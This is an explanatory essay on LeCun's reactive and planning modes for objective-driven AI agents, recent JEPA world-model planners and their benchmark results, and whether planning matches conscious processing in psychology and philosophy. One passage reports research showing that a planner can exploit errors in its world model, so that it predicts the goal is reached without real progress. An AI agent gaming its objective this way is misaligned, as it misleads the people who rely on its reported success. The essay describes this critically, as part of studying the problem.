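# Reactive and planning modes in objective-driven AI agents, and whether they match unconscious and conscious processing

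## What do "reactive", "deliberative" and "conscious" mean here?

A person, animal or machine can arrive at an action by reacting or by planning. An agent that reacts goes straight from the present situation to a response that earlier training has prepared. An agent that plans works out what different actions would lead to and then picks one. Psychologists draw much the same distinction for human thinking, and some designers of artificial agents have adopted it. In a 2022 position paper, the computer scientist Yann LeCun named the two modes of his proposed agent by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" and "System 2". Many people also assume that reacting is unconscious and planning is conscious. If they are right, a machine that plans starts to look like a candidate for consciousness, or at least for something that serves the same function. Whether they are right depends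 a good deal on what each of these words means.

### Reacting and planning

A complicated task that at first demands conscious effort can, with practice, run without it. A learner driver approaching a junction has to think about the mirror, the indicator, the brake, the gear change, and whether a cyclist will be alongside when the car starts to turn. The learner imagines turning now, then imagines waiting, and decides to wait. Some years later, the same person makes the same turn while talking about dinner. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) uses driving as an example of this change.

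The practised driver has mostly stopped picturing outcomes at junctions like this one. The look of the road now sets off the right movements directly. This saves a lot of work, because the options in planning multiply quickly. In *Dual-process theories and consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the neuroscientist Chris Frith mention a maze with five choices between two paths, which makes 32 possible routes. People often cope by ignoring some of the branches, and sometimes miss the best route as a result. Reacting avoids the comparison but requires a great deal of practice beforehand.

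The computational difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether the processing is reactive, deliberative or conscious. Recognising a face takes very complex processing that we don't feel happening. Subtracting 8 from 21 is computationally trivial, yet Dehaene and Naccache point out that it takes conscious effort.

In *Driving without awareness*, Charlton and Starkey (2011) had people drive a simulated road regularly over 12 weeks, two trips a session, to follow the change from effort to routine. The drivers' speed and lane position soon became steadier, and the driving felt easier. Charlton and Starkey's *Driving on familiar roads* (2013) reports that what drivers said they noticed changed with practice in a way that suggested inattention, yet they became more sensitive to changes in the road features that guide the car. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating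 Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on “Autopilot”*, participants were talking of "zoning out" by the fifth and sixth sessions. By the seventh, they were less likely to notice that a building had gone or a traffic sign had changed, but they had got better at spotting missing lane lines.

"Without awareness" is therefore a bit imprecise, because these drivers stopped noticing the buildings but still noticed the lane lines. Reports of what people noticed also depend on memory, so someone who cannot recall the last five miles may have been conscious of every bend and then forgotten them all.

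### Two things that "conscious" can mean

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separates two ideas that the word "consciousness" commonly covers. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block says he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing and being in pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

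Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains "poised" as a disposition. A driver who sees that the light is red is access-conscious of it as long as she is in a position to mention it or draw a conclusion from it, even if she never does.

Blindsight is an example of missing access. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet some of them, when asked to guess, can tell a vertical line from a horizontal one there. The information about the line affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or use it to guide action in the ordinary way, so Block does not count it as access-conscious.

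Block's example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who notices at noon that a pneumatic drill has been going outside the window for some time. On his account, the person heard the drill all along, in the phenomenal sense, but the noise became available to thought only at noon. For the reverse case, access without experience, he imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of what is in his blind field simply comes to him without any visual experience. Block knows of no actual patient like this. The drill case is more familiar, but it doesn't settle whether experience can occur without access, since one could also say that the person had no experience of the noise until noon.

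Block uses the distinction to criticise an argument about routine behaviour. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield observed epileptics who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, reportedly with no consciousness at all. Because these patients also lost their flexibility, the philosopher John Searle concluded that one function of consciousness is to make behaviour flexible and creative. Block thinks arguments of this type confuse the two meanings of consciousness. Losing access would be enough to explain why behaviour becomes rigid, and whether losing experience contributes anything is a separate question.

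### The global workspace

Global workspace theory is primarily a theory of access. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux later turned it into a hypothesis about the brain. In their 2020 review, *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues replace the word "consciousness" with "conscious access" except where they specify otherwise.

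Dehaene (2026) also uses a driving example in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France. He asks his audience to imagine a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on, and asks why the driver is aware of the light but the car, with all its electronics, is not.

His answer begins with the brain's many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces, keeping balance and parsing sentences, which run in parallel without awareness. Their outputs compete for entry to a workspace that can hold very little at any moment. Which one gets in depends on the strength of the signal and on attention. The brain then sends that content to all the other processes at once, which workspace theorists call broadcast. After broadcast, the information that fuel is low can remind the driver of a petrol station a mile back, lead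 her to say something to her passenger and change where she turns next. In the car, the same information only lights a bulb. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, being conscious of something, for humans and other animals, is nothing more than having it enter the workspace.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes some of the evidence that the workspace is a bottleneck. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people alternate between seeing one picture and seeing the other. If two stimuli come in quick succession and people attend to the first, they can miss the second, though they see it well when they don't attend to the first.

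Entry into the workspace is also sudden, at least in Dehaene's version of the theory. In the simulations of *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, every stimulus, however short, set off a brief pulse of activity in the areas closest to the input. Only a stimulus that lasted longer than a threshold duration activated the higher areas, which then fed back down and kept the circuit active. The modellers called this ignition. It involves only part of the network, because the neurons that code for one content stay active together and inhibition suppresses those that code for its competitors.

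Recordings from human brains fit this picture fairly well. Mashour and colleagues report that about the first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be the same whether or not a person consciously perceives a stimulus. The two cases then diverge sharply, with activity surging towards the prefrontal and parietal cortex when the person perceives it. They concede that the P3b wave, a well-known electrical sign of this surge, may partly or wholly reflect what the brain does after perceiving. The timing of ignition is therefore better evidence for a sudden change of some kind than for exactly when awareness begins.

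Dehaene calls a content subliminal if it fails to reach the workspace because the stimulus is too weak, and preconscious if the stimulus is strong but attention is elsewhere. The fuel light would be preconscious just before the driver notices it, and perhaps much of a familiar road is too. Dehaene acknowledges that Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme suspect that preconscious contents are experiences without access. This is the same argument as the one about the drill.

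Accounts differ on whether broadcast also explains experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to go away once scientists can describe in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read the theory as covering both access and experience, though they remark that its proponents are not always clear about which they mean. Block takes phenomenal properties to be distinct from functional ones, and on that view a description of broadcast could not settle the question alone. It seems safest to use "conscious" to mean access-conscious when comparing it with planning, and to treat experience as a separate question.

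### The pairing: two claims, not one

Psychologists call automatic thinking Type 1 processing and deliberate thinking Type 2 processing. Neemeh (2021), in *Smooth coping*, defines them by whether they use working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange what they are currently thinking about. Type 1 processes run by themselves without it, while Type 2 processes use it and are detached from the immediate situation. Shea and Frith give the well-known example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When people are asked the price of the ball, "ten cents" comes to mind at once, but they have to work out the correct answer, five cents. Researchers often tell the two types apart by giving people a second task at the same time, such as identifying letters, which impairs Type 2 processing but hardly affects Type 1.

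Neemeh lists consciousness as a typical feature of Type 2 processing and unconsciousness as a typical feature of Type 1, but rightly leaves both out of the definitions. Dehaene recalls that the psychologist Michael Posner counted being "outside of consciousness" among the marks of an automatic process. Under that definition, nobody could ever find a conscious automatic process.

With the terms defined independently, the common assumption turns out to contain two claims:

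- Whatever is deliberate is conscious.
- Whatever is automatic is unconscious.

The two claims together are called "the pairing" below. Neither implies the other, even though they sound equivalent. In the same way, "all dogs are mammals" does not imply "all mammals are dogs". The two claims also support different conclusions about machines. Someone who argues that LeCun's agent is conscious when it plans relies on the claim that whatever is deliberate is conscious, and must also show that the agent's planning is deliberation in the relevant sense. Someone who argues that the agent is unconscious when it reacts relies on the claim that whatever is automatic is unconscious.

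| | The person is conscious of the content | The person is unconscious of the content |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate process** | A learner weighs turning now against waiting. Fits both claims. | A driver weighs two routes and has no access to either. Would refute "whatever is deliberate is conscious", and leave the other claim standing. |
| **Automatic process** | A practised driver sees a red light and brakes without thinking about it. Would refute "whatever is automatic is unconscious", and leave the other claim standing. | A hand corrects its path towards a target that has moved without the person noticing. Fits both claims. |

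The table follows one by Shea and Frith, who classify representations (the contents the mind works with) as conscious or unconscious, and processes (which lead from some representations to others) as automatic or deliberate. They keep the name Type 1 for automatic processing of conscious contents and call automatic processing of unconscious contents Type 0. They put a question mark in the cell for deliberate processing of unconscious contents.

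To fill that cell, a person would have to be deliberating by some test that does not mention consciousness, while being unable to report the options or put them to general use. One such test might be whether a second task makes the person worse at weighing options that practice has not already settled. An answer that pops into someone's head would not count, because an automatic process might have produced it. A hidden step in an otherwise conscious train of thought would not count either. Shea and Frith suggest that deliberation may itself be a string of automatic steps, with a conscious result between each step and the next.

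Defining access consciousness as availability to reasoning and the like does not rule out cases in the cell. The definition implies that conscious contents are available to deliberate reasoning, but not that deliberate reasoning can use only conscious contents. Shea and Frith require a conscious content to be available fairly widely, so they would not count a content that reached only the reasoning system as conscious.

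A counterexample to "whatever is automatic is unconscious" looks much easier to find. It needs a response that is quick, holds up under a second task and involves no comparison of options, with evidence that the person was conscious of what they were responding to. Braking at a red light seems to qualify. A defender of the claim can reply that it was only about the process, since the driver sees the light and feels her foot go down but is not conscious of how one led to the other. That claim is easier to defend but much weaker, because it allows an automatic response to begin and end with things the person is fully conscious of.

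## How does an objective-driven agent act in each mode?

In LeCun's design, an agent would use Mode 1 to brake at a familiar red light and Mode 2 to work out whether to turn before or after a cyclist. Both modes start from an estimate of the current situation and end with a movement. In Mode 1, a trained policy produces the movement from the estimate in a single pass. In Mode 2, the agent first searches for actions whose predicted results have a low cost.

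*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes how an objective-driven agent would act in each mode. LeCun presents the paper as a vision and readily admits that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. He offers a way of fitting them together.

### The parts of the agent

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the agent into six modules. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a state, which is a list of numbers describing the parts of the world that matter for the task. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The cost module takes a state and returns a single number, the energy, which is high when the state is bad for the agent. A short-term memory holds perceived and predicted states together with their costs. The actor produces the actions, using a policy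 in Mode 1 and an optimiser in Mode 2. The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

The cost has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. A designer builds in the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. In a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low or when something presses too hard on an arm. LeCun wants this part fixed so that the agent cannot drift into bad behaviour. The critic is trained to estimate future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. With a good critic, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still avoid trouble that would come later.

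Both parts are weighted sums of smaller terms, and the configurator sets the weights. It could make the agent focus on a subgoal for a while by raising one weight and lowering the others.

### Mode 1: one pass through a policy

Mode 1 needs only two equations:

- `s[0] = Enc(x)`
- `a[0] = A(s[0])`

Here `x` is the sensor reading, `Enc` is the encoder in the perception module, and `A` is the policy. The agent computes the state, feeds it to the policy and carries out the resulting action. It doesn't use the world model or the cost to choose the action. It may still run the world model for one step, to improve the model by comparing its prediction with what happens.

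A reactive policy can be complex. It can be a large network, and it can read from the short-term memory, for instance to look up what happened a moment ago. It counts as Mode 1 as long as it doesn't search over imagined futures.

Learning is difficult in Mode 1. To improve its policy, the agent needs to know how the cost would change if it acted slightly differently. It can't calculate this directly, because its actions affect the cost only through the real world. It has to try variations and see what happens, which is slow and sometimes dangerous, as it would be for a learner driver finding the right cornering speed by trial and error. LeCun proposes letting the agent try the variations in a world model instead.

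### Mode 2: seven steps

LeCun breaks an episode of Mode 2 into seven steps.

1. Perception produces the current state, `s[0]`, and the cost module computes how bad it is.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, `a[0]`, `a[1]` and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then applies the second action to that prediction, and continues to the end of the sequence: `s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])`.
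4. The cost module evaluates each predicted state and adds up the results: `F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + ... + C(s[T])`.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower `F`. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The agent then observes the world again and starts over.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

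Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. They have used models to predict the effects of actions since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the agent learns the model and the cost function. The agent carries out only the beginning of each plan before planning again, which limits the damage from bad predictions. If the world model is wrong about what will happen five steps from now, the agent will observe the world and replan several times before then.

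In step 5, LeCun hopes to save a lot of work compared with trying action sequences at random. Every module in the design is differentiable, which means that one can calculate its slope, or how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. The second predicted state, and therefore its cost, depends on the second action and on the first predicted state, which in turn depends on the first action. Multiplying the slopes along each path from `F` back to an action, and adding up the products, gives the effect of a small change in that action on the total cost. Programmers use the same calculation to adjust a neural network's weights during training, but here the actor uses it to adjust the actions while the weights stay fixed.

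Gradient-based search works well only when small changes in action cause small changes in cost. When the cost jumps, as it might if a gripper just misses the rim of a cup, LeCun allows for other kinds of search, such as exploring a tree of options and pruning the bad branches.

### A worked example

Suppose the state `s` is a single number, the position of a cart on a track. The cart starts at 0 and should get to 2. Each action `a` moves the cart by `a`, so `Pred(s, a) = s + a`. The cost is the squared distance from the goal, `C(s) = (s - 2)²`. The agent plans two actions.

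The actor first proposes two actions of zero. The world model predicts that the cart will still be at 0 after each action. Each predicted state has a cost of 4, so `F` is 8.

The first action affects the cart's position in both predicted states, and each state contributes -4 to the gradient of the cost, for a total of -8. The second action affects only the last state, so its gradient is -4. With a step size of 0.1, the actor increases the first action by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, which lowers the total cost to 2.08.

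| Gradient steps | Actions | Predicted positions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.2 and 0.56 | 1.2 and 1.76 | 0.70 |
| 15 | close to the best plan | both close to 2 | 0.04 |
| Best possible | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

The best plan is to go straight to 2 and stay there. Most of the improvement comes in the first few steps, and the rest is slow.

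### From Mode 2 to Mode 1

Repeating this search would be wasteful if the cart always had to go to 2. LeCun therefore has the agent train its policy on the results of its own planning. The agent runs Mode 2 from many starting states and records the best first action in each. It then adjusts the policy to bring its output closer to the recorded action. The best first action is 2 when the cart starts at 0, 1.5 when it starts at 0.5, and -1 when it starts at 3. A policy trained on these examples learns `A(s) = 2 - s` and can then output the action in one pass.

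LeCun describes the skill as "compiled" into the policy. This is called amortized inference, because the agent does a slow search during training and spreads that computation over every later use of the fast answer. The practised driver from the last section has gone through something similar, at least on the surface.

If the goal moves to 5, the compiled policy still takes the cart to 2 and leaves it there, at a cost of 9 on every step. Mode 2 only needs the new cost function, `C(s) = (s - 5)²`, and the same search finds the actions 5 and 0. To fix the policy, the agent has to retrain it, or the configurator has to adjust it. An engineer could also train a policy that takes the goal `g` as a second input, `A(s, g) = g - s`, which would handle the new goal immediately. But real tasks are rarely so regular, and such a policy can do badly on goals unlike those in its training.

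The policy can also help Mode 2 instead of replacing it. Suppose training stopped early, and each action the policy proposes covers only nine tenths of the remaining distance to 2. From 0 it proposes an action of 1.8. The world model predicts that the cart will be at 1.8, and from there the policy proposes 0.18. The total cost of this first guess is about 0.04, which gradient descent took 15 steps to reach without the policy's help. The agent can then improve the guess by searching. This is still Mode 2 by definition, even though most of the plan came from the policy, so the boundary between the modes is less sharp in practice than their names suggest.

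LeCun also mentions training a Mode 1 policy directly on an expert's actions. An agent trained this way could respond quickly and competently to a situation without ever having planned a response to it.

### Many policies, one planner

LeCun's agent can run several policies at once, each for its own set of tasks, but it can plan for only one task at a time because it has a single world model "engine". The configurator sets up this engine for each task in turn. A policy needs only one pass through one network, while planning runs the engine repeatedly and, as LeCun describes it, ties up all the agent's resources. He compares this limit to the way people can focus on only one complex task at a time, and suggests that humans and animals also have just one engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex.

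He wants one engine so that knowledge carries over between tasks. If the agent had a separate model for every situation, it couldn't use what it learned about falling objects in the kitchen when it was in the garage. With a shared engine, the agent might even reason by analogy, by applying a model set up for one situation to another.

But the limit of one task at a time is a feature of LeCun's design. Neither the equations nor planning in general requires it. With enough hardware, an engineer could load the same trained world model onto two machines and have each use the same knowledge to plan for a different task.

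### What the working planners can do

Researchers have built a good part of Mode 2, mostly with a type of world model that LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a compact numerical description of future camera images, so it can leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The planners built on it usually have a simpler cost than LeCun describes. Someone gives the agent a picture of the goal, and the cost is the distance between the descriptions of the predicted state and the picture.

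Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried this on real robot arms. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of those recordings, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot movements, succeeded at this pick-and-place task in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

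V-JEPA 2-AC chose the arm's actions with the cross-entropy method, which uses sampling instead of gradients. The method draws a batch of random candidates, predicts the result of each, keeps the best ones and draws the next batch from around them. With 800 candidates per round and ten rounds, it made 8,000 predictions for each action, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Pick-and-place took 18 actions, so moving a cup required nearly five minutes of planning. The same method with Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per action with only a tenth as many candidates.

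In these timed tests, the system planned only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the experimenters also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched from each picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. This is Mode 2 with a very short planning horizon, and the people who chose the pictures did much of the planning ahead.

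Planning has since become much faster. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a small world model that produces a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a planner built on a large pretrained image model. A JEPA can fail in training by giving every image the same description, which makes the next description trivial to predict. To prevent this, the training method adds a single extra term that keeps the descriptions spread out. The planner plans five model steps ahead, or 25 time steps in the simulation. It carries out the whole plan before observing again, so it corrects itself less often than LeCun's agent would.

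It succeeded in 96% of trials on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. However, the goals were at most 25 time steps away, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons as a limitation of their method.

Their cost also differs from LeCun's sum because it counts only the last predicted state. In the cart example, the actions 2 and 0 would be no better than 1 and 1, or even 10 and -8, since all three pairs end at 2. This is fine if the agent only has to arrive, but it would matter if some of the places along the way were dangerous.

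### Planning further ahead

Longer plans cause several problems. Small prediction errors build up because the world model bases each prediction on its previous one. The number of possible plans multiplies, as in the maze with 32 routes. Many tasks also require the agent to move away from the goal temporarily. If the goal picture shows a cup on the far side of the table, the arm must first go to where the cup is now, which can make the scene look less like the picture.

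*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed every pick-and-place trial when it had a goal picture but no intermediate ones. The researchers then added a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. An upper planner uses this model to search for a rough route to the goal. The first state on that route becomes the target for a lower planner, in place of an intermediate picture, and the lower planner works out the movements. Both planners plan again as new images arrive. With this setup, the arm moved the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%.

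LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Researchers there and at New York University developed the newest version, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which gives each level of the hierarchy its own way of describing the world. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. The upper levels learned to track the robot's location and ignore the position of its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. Distance from the goal, measured at the top level, therefore depends on where the robot is and much less on whether its legs match the goal picture.

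A one-level planner solved 18% of these mazes, and a three-level planner solved 73% with less computation. Most of the gain came from planning at several levels. When Zhang and colleagues planned only at the bottom level and used the higher levels only to measure distance, success was between 21% and 31%. But the three-level version did poorly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to give it enough training data. The paper also checks plans against real robot video, but does not use them to move an arm.

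### Gradients or sampling?

LeCun's paper leans towards gradient methods, but the results so far are mixed. When Maes and colleagues compared methods on Push-T, sampling reached 96% and three gradient methods reached between 26% and 84%. Their own planner uses sampling.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the difficulty. A gradient planner has to work back through a long chain of predictions, which makes the calculation unstable. It can also get stuck on a plan that heads straight for the goal and into a wall. The paper's planner, GRASP, chooses the intermediate states as well as the actions, and adds a penalty whenever a chosen state differs from the world model's prediction. This lets it work on all parts of the plan at once. It also adds random noise to the states to help it escape dead ends, and periodically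 returns to ordinary gradient descent to refine the plan.

For plans of 40 actions on Push-T, GRASP was about as successful as sampling (59% against 61%) and took 8.5 seconds instead of 35. For plans of 60 actions, sampling dropped to 7% and GRASP to 26%. At 80 actions, GRASP was still the best but succeeded only 10% of the time. A plan counted as successful if it reached the goal inside the learned model, so the real success rates might be lower.

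Psenka and colleagues also found that a planner can exploit errors in its world model. A change to a state, too small to correspond to anything in the real scene, could make the model predict that the goal was one step away. GRASP avoids this by ignoring the slopes for those changes. The finding makes one of LeCun's claims for his approach seem too strong. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as telling Newsweek that one can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". By construction, the agent looks for actions with a low *predicted* cost, and it accomplishes the goal only if the prediction is right and the cost measures what people wanted.

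### Does planning beat reacting?

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* also compares planners with trained policies on Push-T. The policies take the goal as an input, as `A(s, g)` does in the cart example.

| Success on Push-T | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (GCIQL) | 40% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Policy with two levels (HIQL) | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| Planner with one level | 84% | 55% | 17% |
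| Planner with two levels | 89% | 78% | 61% |

Whether planning beats reacting depends a lot on how well the agent can plan. Planning wins easily when the goal is near, but when it is 75 steps away, the one-level planner has lost its advantage and only the two-level planner is still well ahead. The same happened in mazes with layouts none of the systems had seen in training. In the hardest ones, the one-level planner solved 44%, the two-level policy 48% and the two-level planner 83%.

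On the real robot arm, one policy, π0.5-DROID, which goes from camera images and a written instruction to movements, nearly matched the two-level planner at moving the cup. It succeeded in 68% of trials, against 70% for the planner. It did worse with the box, at 36% against 60%, although it was trained on far more data. The comparison is rough because π0.5-DROID received its goal as words and the planner received a picture.

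These results don't test LeCun's idea of compiling plans into a policy, because the policies in the table learned from recorded data by reinforcement learning, not from a planner's outputs. It would be interesting to see how close a compiled policy could come to the two-level planner's 61%.

### What is still missing

Some other systems do use compilation. MuZero, a game-playing program that *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) mentions as a success in a limited domain, trains its policy to match the results of its own search, then uses the policy to guide the next search. Dreamer and related systems train a policy on imagined experience and don't need the world model when they act. The JEPA planners mostly don't do this yet. Assran and colleagues mention, as future work, a policy that would give the planner its starting guess. *FF-JEPA* (2026) comes a little closer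 by training a network on demonstrations to propose subgoals for the planner, though its results on Push-T are preliminary.

LeCun also wants the world model to predict several possible futures, because other drivers, for example, may or may not give way. Most JEPA planners predict only one. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes adding probabilities and is a different system from V-JEPA 2, describes existing JEPA world models as deterministic. These planners also lack LeCun's rich cost module. Their cost is the distance to a goal picture, which doesn't include drives such as hunger or curiosity, and they have no critic to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan.

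The largest gap in LeCun's account is how the configurator works. He writes equations for both modes and explains how to train the policy and the critic, but he mainly lists what the configurator should do: prepare perception for the task, set up the world model, choose the weights in the cost and adjust the policies. Meta AI's summary says that it does this "possibly" by changing the parameters of the other modules, so the mechanism remains unspecified.

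In the working systems, people do most of the configurator's job. They pick the task, supply a picture of the goal, and choose how far ahead to plan and how long to search. Hierarchical planners have automated one part of the job, choosing subgoals. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* similarly criticizes current AI systems in general because engineers fix in advance how they learn and run. It proposes an automatic orchestrator called System M, which, like the configurator, is still only a proposed design.

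LeCun's account also lacks a rule for switching between the two modes. A practised driver who sees a child run into the road has to stop relying on routine. In LeCun's agent, the configurator would presumably make that switch, but he doesn't say what would prompt it to do so, or whether it would itself react or plan.

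## Who pairs planning with consciousness, and do psychologists agree?

LeCun's equations for the two modes don't include consciousness. The idea that his agent would be conscious in Mode 2 and unconscious in Mode 1 must come from elsewhere, most likely from the comparison with Kahneman's two systems. Some AI researchers link planning with consciousness, although LeCun himself offers little support for the idea. Psychologists used to make the link routinely, but several have since dropped it from their definitions, and some doubt that the two even reliably tend to occur together.

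### What AI researchers say

LeCun bases his analogy with System 1 and System 2 on reasoning. He uses "reasoning" very broadly, to mean any search for a solution that satisfies constraints or has low energy.

LeCun calls consciousness a rather speculative topic because it is so hard to define, and he declines to guess whether some version of his architecture could have anything like it. He only mentions that Dehaene and his collaborators distinguish two types of consciousness, C1, which has to do with directing attention, and C2, which requires an ability to monitor oneself. He thinks this self-monitoring may resemble the configurator's job. He does expect agents of this kind to have an equivalent of emotions, with the intrinsic cost corresponding to pain or hunger and the critic's predictions corresponding to fear.

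Later in the paper, he does speculate that if the human brain has a single world model engine, this may explain why people can do only one "conscious" (his quotation marks) reasoning and planning task at a time. He also offers a "highly-speculative" idea that the illusion of consciousness may be a side effect of a part of the brain that works like the configurator. A brain large enough to contain many independent world models might not need the configurator, and the illusion would then disappear.

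LeCun speculates that the illusion of consciousness comes from having to share one world-model engine among many tasks, which does not imply that planning itself is conscious. A brain with many world models could presumably still plan, and might even make several plans at once, but on this account it would do so without the illusion. The configurator also works in both modes, adjusting the policy in Mode 1 and the world model in Mode 2. Anyone who takes the speculation seriously would therefore have to expect some trace of the illusion in reactive behaviour too, or explain why setting up a planner produces it when setting up a policy does not.

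Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal institute Mila, has linked planning with consciousness more directly. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), he proposed that learning systems should have a bottleneck like the one in workspace theories. In a 2019 lecture on moving deep learning from System 1 to System 2, he listed "unconscious" under System 1 and both "conscious" and "planning" under System 2.

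Researchers in Montreal have also built agents that plan "consciously". Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes one that represents its surroundings as a set of objects. Before the agent predicts the result of an action, an attention mechanism scores each object's relevance to that action, keeps a few objects, and gives the others a weight of exactly zero. The world model predicts changes using only the remaining objects, and the agent then updates its full description of the scene with those changes. Similarly, a driver planning a turn might think about the cyclist and the kerb and ignore the shop signs. Zhao found that this filter made the agent considerably better at tasks that differed from those in its training.

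In this work, "conscious" mostly means selective. Zhao defines C1 as the ability to act with awareness of the relevant things in the environment, and treats the agent's focus on part of the scene as a computational description of C1. But an agent that fed every object to its world model would still be planning, and an engineer could also filter the objects given to a reactive policy. Filtering and planning are separate, so even under this definition, the example doesn't show that a planning agent must be conscious.

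### What Kahneman's label stood for

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which LeCun cites, Kahneman describes System 2 as the part of the mind that directs attention to effortful work, such as long multiplication, and associates it with the experience of choosing and concentrating. He writes that when people think of themselves, they identify with System 2, the conscious, reasoning self. He also warns that the two systems are fictitious characters and that neither is located in one part of the brain.

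Kahneman was popularising a distinction that many psychologists had already drawn. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, listed fourteen pairs of labels from different theories, such as "automatic" and "controlled" or "impulsive" and "reflective". Almost all the theorists agreed that some processes are unconscious, rapid and automatic, and that others are conscious, slow and deliberative. Evans also compiled the attributes they had given to the two kinds of thinking into a table of 22 contrasts, from speed and effort to evolutionary age.

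Evans doubted that the two columns of this table described two systems. The automatic column seemed especially mixed, since it contained both vision, which is very old, and the automatic parts of language, which are recent and distinctively human. Some automatic skills, like driving, had started out conscious. But there was also good evidence that people can learn to control a complicated system without ever knowing a rule they could state. He therefore used "automatic" without assuming anything about how a person acquired the process. A Mode 1 policy can likewise come from the agent's own planning or from an expert's example.

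The conscious column also had problems. According to Evans, many researchers had found that unconscious processes control people's behaviour without their noticing, and that conscious reasoning then supplies a made-up explanation. If so, some of what feels like deliberation happens after the decision has been made.

Evans also noticed that many of the theories' claims about conscious processes relied, often implicitly, on the assumptions that people are aware of whatever is in their working memory and that conscious thinking passes through it one step at a time. This would explain why conscious thinking is slow and can't handle much at once, but it also makes it easy to argue in a circle. If "conscious" means being in working memory, and "deliberate" means using working memory, then deliberate thinking is conscious by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. Evans remarked that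 sceptics might think the theories' only firm foundation was the distinction between a conscious working memory system and everything else.

### Typical, but not part of the definition

Five years later, Evans defended the distinction in a paper with Keith Stanovich, the psychologist whose book had popularised the names System 1 and System 2 among researchers. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) drops those names because they suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. It returns to Type 1 and Type 2, and separates the features that define each type from those that usually accompany it.

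Like Neemeh, they use working memory to tell the types apart, but they add another feature for each. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears, without instructions from higher-level processes. A Type 2 process involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which is keeping imagined situations separate from the real one. For example, a driver who imagines pulling out in front of a cyclist must not end up believing she has done it. Decoupling lets people simulate an action and consider its consequences before taking it.

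Evans and Stanovich put consciousness among the typical features, along with speed and several others. They call the conscious/nonconscious distinction "highly problematic" as a way of defining the two types of processing. They argue that definitions of consciousness are vague and disputed, and that both types can have conscious and nonconscious aspects. They admit that their own long tables of paired features helped spread the older view, because readers took them to mean that the features always occur together.

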